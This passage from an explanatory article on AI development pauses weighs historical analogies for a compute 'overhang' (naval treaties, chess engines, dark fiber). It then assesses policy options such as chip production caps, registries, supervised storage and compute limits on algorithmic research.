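The search found hardly any pauses imposed from outside, so it provides little evidence of how often an overhang follows one. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog also suggested that AI could be an exception to the historical pattern. Progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, but progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper with or without a pause.

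Another commenter proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example, since they limited battleships while aircraft improved. By the commenter's figures, US naval tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, after the treaties had lapsed. The AI Impacts researcher found an apparent overhang for the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded the researcher that the tonnage data were too unreliable to use. The United States was also fighting a world war, so it would have built many ships anyway.

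#### Old computers running modern chess programs

Chess gives one measure of how much unused potential a stock of hardware can hold. In 1997 it took IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In a 2020 study on the forum LessWrong, Michael Hippke estimated that the modern program Stockfish could play at that level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Chess software had become roughly 100 times more efficient.

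The computers of the 1990s therefore had an overhang in the original sense, because they could have run far better chess programs if anyone had known how to write them. Nobody was banned from trying, though, and the improvements arrived over many years. The study is good evidence that better software can make old hardware much more capable, but it is poor evidence about a pause, in which hardware would keep improving while software development stopped.

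#### Unused fiber after 2001

The fiber-optic boom is a closer match for stockpiled chips. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more cable than their customers needed. After the crash of 2000 to 2002, most of the fiber in the United States was "dark", or unused. Several companies went bankrupt, and the price of long-distance capacity collapsed.

The surplus of fiber didn't make internet traffic leap. Owners put the fiber into use over many years as demand grew, and cheap capacity helped new online services develop. Companies also laid new cable more slowly, and critics of the overhang argument expect chipmakers to cut back in the same way. But the fiber surplus came from a lack of customers, and no law prevented anyone from using it. Fiber also stays useful for decades, and newer equipment at its ends lets the same strand carry more data. AI chips don't stay useful for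 that long, so an overhang of chips would lose most of its importance if it weren't used soon.

### Limiting the stockpile

A government worried about an overhang could limit chips as well as training. Measures range from caps on production to inspections of existing chips.

#### Caps on production or construction

A cap on chip production is the most direct way to limit the overhang. If no new chips are made, the world ends the pause with the computing power it had at the start. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors would also have few places to watch.

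As a side effect, such a cap would make existing chips hold their value much better, because they would become scarce and would no longer compete with better ones. Owners would then have a stronger reason to hoard them, and smugglers to trade them. The cap would also do nothing about the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold, or about better algorithms.

The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes instead that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data center capacity each can build. Large data centers are easy to see from space, but a limit on gigawatts wouldn't count chips stored in a warehouse. It would also allow owners to replace old chips with more efficient ones. A gigawatt of GB200s has about 1.7 times as much computing power as a gigawatt of H100s.

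#### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each chip, and a location check confirms that the chip is where its owner says it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the text of a treaty under which countries would halt work toward superintelligence. It also has an appendix on finding and monitoring existing chips.

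Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, relies on the same idea. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that each side would audit the other's data centers until it was confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were in monitored sites. Auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips also went to monitored sites. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. Those who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

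Monitoring would miss the remaining chips. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading developers had before the deal. For comparison, a thirtieth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is about 58,000 H100-equivalents. They could perform 10^26 operations in about 50 days, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that. A secret project of that size couldn't keep up with the open industry of 2026, but it could train a model comparable in scale to many released that year.

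A registry also doesn't reduce the number of chips. Monitored chips would already have power, cooling and networks, so if the agreement collapsed, their owners could switch them to training within days.

A registry does let regulators end the pause gradually by releasing the chips for training in stages. Belrose objects that this only partly solves the problem, because the computing power legally available for training would still grow faster than normal. If regulators spread a 5.3-fold overhang over two years, for example, that computing power would grow 5.3-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. If they spread it over four years, it would grow 3.5-fold a year, which is still fast but much less sudden than an eightfold rise in six months. Belrose also doubts that governments would manage such a careful schedule.

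#### Supervised storage

Governments could instead require owners to put some chips in guarded warehouses. Inspectors could check them easily, since a chip without power can't train anything. If a country broke the agreement and seized the chips, installing them would still take weeks at a prepared site and much longer without one, so other countries would have some time to respond.

Storing a million H100s would cost about $14 billion a year, because each one loses about $14,000 a year in value and interest in the worked example. Owners would want compensation, and customers would lose the use of the chips. Undeclared chips would also stay out of storage. Some supporters of a long pause would destroy existing chips instead. That would remove the reserve for good, but it is harder to agree on because a country couldn't get its chips back if others cheated.

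#### Caps on computing power and better algorithms

All these measures limit hardware. To find out whether they would also slow the improvement of algorithms, Peter Barnett studied 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). For each innovation, Barnett estimated how many total operations the original experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

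About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a limit on total operations equal to the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model, GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no computation because they only made the same calculations run more efficiently, though testing some of them still took many chips. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight GPUs. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

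This finding counts against a pause that relies on chip limits. Researchers could keep finding better methods with a few chips each, and developers could apply all those methods to the full stock when the pause ended. That would move the outcome from the first row of the earlier table, where a two-year pause leaves a 14-month delay, toward the last row, where it leaves almost none.

The result may not hold for future methods. Among experiments that needed substantial computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and caps below that level could slow research considerably. The study also counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, many later tests at full scale, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However,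 researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so the caps might have blocked fewer innovations than the study estimates. Barnett recommends combining caps with other measures, such as laws that restrict the research itself.
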